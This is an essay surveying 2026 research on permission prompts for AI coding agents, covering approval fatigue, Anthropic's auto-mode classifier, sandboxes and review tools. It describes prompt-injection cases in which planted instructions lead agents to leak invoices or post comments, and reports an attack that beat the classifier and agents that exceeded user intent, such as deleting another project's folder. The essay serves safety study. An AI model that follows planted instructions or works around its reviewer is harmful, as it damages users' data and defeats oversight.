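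Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of whether people catch dangerous actions. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study with Claude Code, its coding agent. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

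The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier, here a language model, decides whether to allow or block an action in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89.0%. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

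Anthropic reports that the classifier alone caught 800 commands and the testers alone caught six. The other figures follow from those:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the classifier caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The testers refused only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, where a second opinion would have been most useful, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. However, they had to answer every prompt, and someone who saw only a few doubtful commands a day might read them more carefully.

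Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published these results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers worked in an environment where a bad command could not destroy anything of their own, and developers might look harder at a command that could delete their work. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random, so some of the fall from 17% to 5% may reflect differences between testers. Copilot's prompts also differ from Claude Code's. These factors could change the numbers a good deal, but they seem unlikely to close a gap of 75 percentage points.

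Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval as containing a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and the two groups may have been doing different work.

### Reading a 97% approval rate

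Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that many approve by reflex. The rate alone does not prove it because, as Anthropic acknowledges, most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If only two commands in a hundred deserve refusal, a perfectly attentive developer will approve 98%.

The same product's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they evidently don't accept everything. They may read plans more closely because developers usually have opinions about how the agent should do the job. But they can also reject a plan because it is clumsy or not what they had in mind, and few people have such objections to a command that lists files. The difference between 3% and 39% could therefore come from closer reading, worse proposals or both. The experiment avoids this ambiguity because every swapped command deserved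 a refusal.

Developers describe themselves as more careful than the testers in Anthropic's experiment were. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds". Three quarters said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. If developers do this, Anthropic's testers should have noticed a clearly dangerous command, but 86% of them approved one.

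*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) reports on a smaller group of 16 AI agent users. Only three said they read prompts carefully, and thirteen used "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 described a weakness with no demonstrated harm. Failures of user review contributed to the problem in 105 reports. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt hadn't given them enough information, with some overlap. These counts can't show how often approval fails, since hardly anyone posts about the commands that went well. But they do show that attention is only part of the problem, since someone can read "python3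 setup.py" carefully and still not know what the script will do.

### Keep asking people, but show them more

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) argues that people have to stay involved. A reviewing model can't work out everything the user would permit from a request as vague as "fix this bug", and some of what it needs to know is only in the user's head. An attacker who can manipulate the agent may also be able to manipulate the model that reviews it. Wang and colleagues found that 15 of 21 production agents asked for approval at runtime as of April 2026, which they see as practical support for human judgment.

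That support has weakened because Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August. The argument about intent is stronger, but knowing what you want doesn't help if you don't read the approval prompt. Wang and colleagues accept this, writing that frequent approvals turn users into "OK-button machines", and they want researchers to design better ways to ask for approval.

There is some evidence that stopping risky actions for approval helps. Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, added an approval layer to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine. The layer let known-safe calls through and held or blocked risky ones. In tests of 47 attack scenarios with six language models, it stopped between one and eight more attacks than the agent did alone, depending on the model. GPT 5.3 Codex gained the most, with the share of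 attacks blocked rising from 48.9% to 65.9%. But they left tests with human operators for future work, so these figures show how often the layer intercepted an attack, not whether a person would have refused it.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with people. In its leading example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a report, and the agent then asks to send that report to the auditor. The recipient and the file name both look right, so a prompt about the last step gives the user no reason to refuse.

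They gave 80 unpaid volunteers one of four prompt designs, 20 people to each. Every participant judged six harmless requests and six that broke the user's instructions:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
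| Also the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's overall consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. It is uncertain whether rearranging that information also helped, because after adjustment the plausible range runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. VS Code's prompts show the tool and its inputs, so they are closest to the second row.

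The VS Code team considered adding detail to the trust dialog but decided that it would be too much, and the same worry applies here. The volunteers made only 12 decisions each, and half of the requests were bad, whereas a developer may go weeks without seeing a malicious request. At 33 seconds each, 50 prompts would take almost half an hour. Detail also helps only if the approved action is the one that runs, and Hossain and colleagues cite research showing that the two can differ.

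### Ask less often

Better ways to save approvals could reduce the number of prompts. Li and colleagues built ConLeash, a program that sits between an agent and its MCP servers and offers approvals with limits, such as "always allow" for searches in one folder. If the agent later searches elsewhere, ConLeash asks again. Their 16 participants chose a limited "always allow" in 46.3% of decisions and the usual kind, which covers everything a tool can do, in 13.3%. About 42% of tool calls ran without a prompt because an earlier approval covered them. The sample is small, but the result suggests that people will accept narrower permissions if offered them.

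Rules written in advance did worse than approving or denying each action in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The study had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or denied every action and blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money, and blocked 39.6% (97 of 245).

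The main reason was that people hesitated to commit to a decision in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the excessive actions came back to them as prompts, and they approved two thirds of those. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but this did not make them stricter. In a third group, a model could approve some actions on its own, but it referred all seven excessive actions to the user, so that group's 53.9% also reflects people's decisions. Yan later recruited extra participants only for the group with rules, which makes the comparison less reliable, and developers may behave differently when working with code.

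Computer simulations in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) also suggest that reducing the number of prompts helps only if the remaining ones are the important ones. The ranking of approval policies depended on an assumption about how quickly the simulated user tired.

Given the 39% rejection rate, developers could be asked to approve a plan instead of each step. This works for mistakes that are visible from the start, such as an agent that intends to rewrite half the program to fix one function, but it works less well against prompt injection. In the calendar example, the developer would have approved a plan to fetch the issue and summarize it. That plan would not have mentioned posting a comment, because the agent had not yet read the stranger's sentence. Approving plans therefore protects the developer only if some other control keeps the agent to the plan.

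### Let a model review

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a different approach, in which a classifier reviews most of the agent's actions. File reads and edits within the project skip the classifier. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, get a quick check, and those that look suspicious get a slower check that reasons about them. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages it has read, so planted instructions can't reach the classifier directly and the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. A separate scanner looks for injected instructions in what the agent reads and adds a warning when it finds them.

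When the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by employees and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. When it missed one, it had usually recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it, a weakness Wang and colleagues would expect. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure and was arguably a step backward for someone who checks every action. The safety company Apollo Research later attacked the classifier, and Anthropic strengthened it, reducing its miss rate on Apollo's attacks from 12% to 7%.

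For prompt injection, Anthropic commissioned a test from another company, Trajectory Labs. It ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each:

| Model and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 with auto mode | 0% |
| The same Claude models with no permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with its own automatic reviewer | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access | 19.03% |

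These Claude models resisted nearly every attack even without auto mode. If each of the three faced all 720 attempts, the 0.09% that succeeded is about two in 2,160. Auto mode could hardly have improved on that, so the zero that Anthropic presents as a success for it is weak evidence of how well it would protect a model that had already fallen for an attack. The Codex results are more informative about reviewers in general. OpenAI's reviewer cut successful attacks by more than two thirds, though it still let through about 42 of 720. Trajectory Labs had optimized its attacks against an older Claude model, and the test did not include people answering prompts.

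The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but noted that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He wanted more independent confirmation of the injection results, and doubted that any version could stop an attack in which a project's ordinary-looking setup instructions install a malicious package. Less than three weeks later, Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an injection attack that, by Rehberger's account, beat auto mode 80% of the time. The result of zero successes in 720 attempts therefore applies only to the 72 scenarios tested, and attackers can write others.

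A reviewer that looks for dangerous actions can also miss actions that merely go beyond what the user agreed to. Li and colleagues replayed 50 real VS Code Copilot sessions, in which they had identified 291 calls that exceeded an earlier approval. Auto mode stopped six of them, and ConLeash flagged 278. In one session, an agent working on one project deleted a folder in another, and auto mode allowed it as an ordinary file operation. Li and colleagues designed ConLeash to detect this kind of call, so the comparison favors it, and they describe the two tools as complementary.

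VS Code's Assisted permissions also relies on a model's judgment, but Anthropic's figures are only for its own classifier. The model that reviews Copilot's tool calls could make more or fewer mistakes.

### Limit what the agent can reach

Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. With a sandbox, it matters less whether the model, the reviewer or the developer was fooled.

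Anthropic objects that sandboxes are safe but take a lot of upkeep, since each new capability needs configuring and many tasks need the network. Zhong and colleagues found similar problems in their reports, where sandboxes had blocked test suites and builds, and repeated offers to rerun a command outside the sandbox pushed users to turn it off. An agent inside the sandbox could also still delete the project's own files.

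An alternative to approval prompts is to let the agent work and have the user review the results. YoloFS, an experimental file system for Linux, holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. It also shows the agent which files each command changed, so that the agent can undo the changes. In 11 tasks where a routine command secretly did damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it mistook the damage for normal behavior, but the changes were still held for the user to review. On 112 simple file tasks, users would have had to step in an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS, compared with 1.3 times for Copilot CLI.

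This replaces many questions about commands with one about their effects, which a developer is better able to judge. She still has to read the list of changes, and a long one could tire her as well. YoloFS can't undo the leak once an agent has read a secret and sent it out, so it prompts her before the agent opens sensitive files. It covers only files, so it could not have blocked the comment in the calendar example.
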